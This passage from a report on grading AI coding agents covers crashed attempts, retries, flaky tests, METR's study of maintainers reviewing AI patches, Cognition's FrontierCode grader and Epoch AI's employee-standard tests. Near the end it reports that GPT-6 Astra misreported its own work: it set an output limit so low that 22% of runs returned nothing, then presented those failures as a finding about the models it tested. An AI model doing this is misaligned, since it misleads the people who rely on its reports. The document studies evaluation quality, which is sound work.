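| Retry them, and 60% pass | 60/100 | 60% |
| Retry them, and 20% pass | 56/100 | 56% |

Counting crashes as failures lowers the agent's score for faults in the machine. Leaving them out is fair only if crashes are random, and often they are not, since demanding tasks are more likely to run out of memory. Anthropic found that most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway, which suggests that leaving them out would have made its scores too high.

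When Buchanan and colleagues analyzed why attempts failed, they excluded about 27% of all attempts as infrastructure failures, such as sandbox crashes and interruptions at the model provider. Z.ai reports that environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.4% to 57.9%. One of these fixes was to install a missing software package, without which the agent crashed.

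It is best to retry a failed attempt when the cause clearly lies outside the agent, such as an outage at the model provider. The harness should retry only when the error shows such a cause. If it retried every failure once, a task that the agent solves half the time would pass 75% of the time, and the score reported as pass@1 would actually be pass@2.

A published limit is part of the task, so when an agent exceeds it, the harness should grade whatever the agent left behind. Buchanan and colleagues graded attempts that ran out of time this way, and 11.8% of them passed.

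Flaky tests need a narrower rule. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a Django task that could fail during the clean-up after its tests, even with the reference patch. The report ignores that failure only if the error matches the known one exactly and nothing else failed. Ding and colleagues had no such rule for an intermittent crash in one part of their study. Their plan required the reference patch to pass every run, so when the crash occurred in one of those runs, they had to declare that part inconclusive.

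SWE-bench counts a missing verdict as a failure. Liu and colleagues recommend deciding before the run how to count missing verdicts, and publishing the number of them beside the score. In the example, a reader who knew that ten verdicts were missing could calculate that the score would have been between 54% and 64% if every attempt had finished.

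## Comparing test verdicts with maintainers' decisions

Hidden tests check how software behaves. The maintainers of an open-source project, who have the final say on whether to accept a change, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to modify later. A patch can therefore be functionally correct without being *mergeable*, or acceptable to the maintainers.

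Maintainers' decisions provide a standard that doesn't depend on the benchmark's tests or on another language model. This standard is also stricter than the one in the studies described so far, so when maintainers reject a patch that passed the tests, the test result isn't necessarily wrong.

### METR's study of 296 changes

In March 2026, METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared test verdicts with maintainers' decisions on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from four Claude models and GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

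METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub much as they normally would. They accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change, and mixed in 47 reference patches that the projects had already merged.

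The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 reference patches, or about 68%. They rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to a mergeable change, so some of the rejections seem to be due to subjective judgment in the last step of a review.

METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. A score of 100% would mean maintainers accepted its changes as often as changes the project had already merged. The test scores stay the same because every reference patch passes the tests.

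This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with the maintainers as the grader, a false-negative rate of 32% and a false-positive rate of zero. It assumes that every reference patch deserved to be merged, that maintainers reject good changes equally often regardless of who wrote them, and that they never accept a bad change.

METR reports the gap between tests and maintainers with and without the adjustment. The average scores in this table follow from those two gaps and the 68% baseline:

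| | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| Adjusted | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

METR reports that roughly half of the passing changes were unmergeable. The share calculated from the averages is about 61% before the adjustment and 42% after it.

The adjusted gap's standard error of 2.7 points leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 reference patches, the true acceptance rate could be from about 54% to 80%, and that alone would put the gap between 16 and 29 points. The gap also varied by project, at 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their gaps could reflect either a strict reviewer or a demanding project.

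There is much weaker evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is growing. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only the four models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores. These trends are based on only four or five models, which is too few to establish whether the gap is growing.

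### Broken code and untidy code

Maintainers had three main reasons to refuse a change that had passed the tests:

- It did not solve the problem, or it had bugs.
- It broke other code in the project.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

If the maintainers were right, patches that passed the tests but were refused for either of the first two reasons are false positives. If the benchmark is meant to measure correct behaviour, a clumsy patch that fixes the bug should still pass, and its refusal for poor quality shows only that maintainers require more than the tests check.

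The 24.2-point gap includes refusals over behaviour and refusals over quality, so it is not an estimate of the false-positive rate. Wang and colleagues looked only at behaviour and estimated that 11% of accepted patches on the same benchmark were wrong. Their agents were different, but a figure much lower than METR's 42% is consistent with many of the maintainers' objections being about quality.

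The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Acceptance hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many rejections shifted from failed tests to quality problems alone. A benchmark score can therefore rise considerably while maintainers accept hardly any more of a model's work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

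Unlike in ordinary reviews, the maintainers had no continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every proposed change, so METR told them the changes had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The maintainers may have recognised some of the reference patches, since these were already part of their projects.

The models also had only one attempt at each task, while a human contributor would usually get comments and revise the work. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well behind the best models, so the size of the gap may have changed.

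### One valid patch in 27 issues

METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would have refused every change that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue, or 3.7%. This rate looks far too low compared with audits of SWE-bench Verified, in which OpenAI found serious flaws in at least 16.4% of the tasks and Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% for overly strict tests.

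The audits count tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, while METR counts issues on which the tests did reject one. The older models METR tested probably wrote more wrong patches than current ones do, so strict tests had fewer correct patches to reject. Also, if the tests rejected a patch that works but is badly written, an audit would count a false negative, but METR's check would not if the maintainers refused the patch for its style.

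The samples were also chosen differently. OpenAI reviewed tasks that a strong model kept failing, which favours tasks with strict tests. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check and were not a random sample.

One issue in 27 (3.7%) is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. If 19% of the failing changes were mergeable, the tests would be rejecting about a quarter of all mergeable changes, and the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12. METR's correction used the 3.7% figure and changed the results very little. There is probably still a gap, but its size depends on the share of failing changes that were mergeable, which the study estimated from only 27 issues.

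### FrontierCode: writing the maintainers' standards into a grader

Because asking maintainers to read every patch is slow and expensive, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has them write down their standards once so that a program can apply them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of FrontierCode, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers built the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

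The grader combines several methods:

| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs hidden tests. On complex tasks, a language model first adapts the tests or the code so that differences such as function names don't matter |
| Damage to existing code, build and style | Runs commands that must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
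| Scope | Limits which files the agent may change, and by how much |
| Code quality | A language model compares the change with written criteria |

Maintainers mark each criterion as either a *blocker*, meaning they wouldn't merge a change that fails it, or a lesser sign of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of criteria it meets. The average score is therefore not a pass@1 score. An average of 45% could mean that half the attempts clear the blockers and score 90%, or that three quarters do and score 60%.

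One task shows how much stricter this standard is than a test of behaviour. The agent has to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to `std::cerr`, the standard error stream. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, the warning would be split between two places. The patch scores zero because a blocker requires the whole message to go through the new function.

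To validate the criteria, each task's author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then wrote an unusual but valid one to see whether the grader would reject it. The author also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that their scores were spread out. Experienced reviewers and a Cognition researcher then examined every task.

These are sensible checks for false positives and false negatives, but they test the grader on solutions that people wrote for the purpose. Lu and colleagues do not report how often the grader's verdicts match those of maintainers who review new model patches without seeing the criteria. Their headline figure is also ambiguous, because they describe it in one place as an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-bench Pro and in another as 81% fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks.

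Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) keeps most of this method. It draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1 and has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

The reference solution differs from the projects' own merged change in 80% of the tasks, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle errors in unusual cases. An automated audit also found a security vulnerability in one project's merged change. Merged human code is therefore an imperfect standard, which may help explain why METR's maintainers rejected a third of it.

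| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 points |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 points |
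| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 points |

These scores are far below those on SWE-bench Verified, but FrontierCode also uses harder tasks, so the difference can't be attributed to the grading standard alone. In the first version of FrontierCode, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, with the same kind of grading for both. METR, by contrast, applied two standards to the same patches.

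Cognition also has a commercial interest in the benchmark, since *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted the company's own model, SWE-2, with its score on version 1.1. The new version does not favor SWE-2, which fell from third to sixth of the eight models. But Cognition has kept the tasks private to prevent contamination, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the grading. Epoch AI labeled the previous version "Not enough info" in its review, *FrontierCode 1.1*.

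### Epoch AI grades models on its own work

Epoch AI has used a similar standard for work well beyond code, asking whether the organisation would accept it from an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a first round in *The Epoch Brief*. It took place in October and covered six models and 11 tasks, which included designing graphics, building data tools and planning research. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would have, its own workspace and one attempt without help.

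*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores models by the share of an employee's requirements that their output met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%, but the paper stresses that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A check that only confirmed that the experiment had run and produced a report would have missed this.

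*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of benchmark results. One of those two, Claude Fable 5.2, had just set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

This result shows that a model can lead on benchmark scores and still fall short of what an employer expects from its staff. It does not prove that the benchmarks behind the index have grading errors, because their tasks differ from Epoch's.
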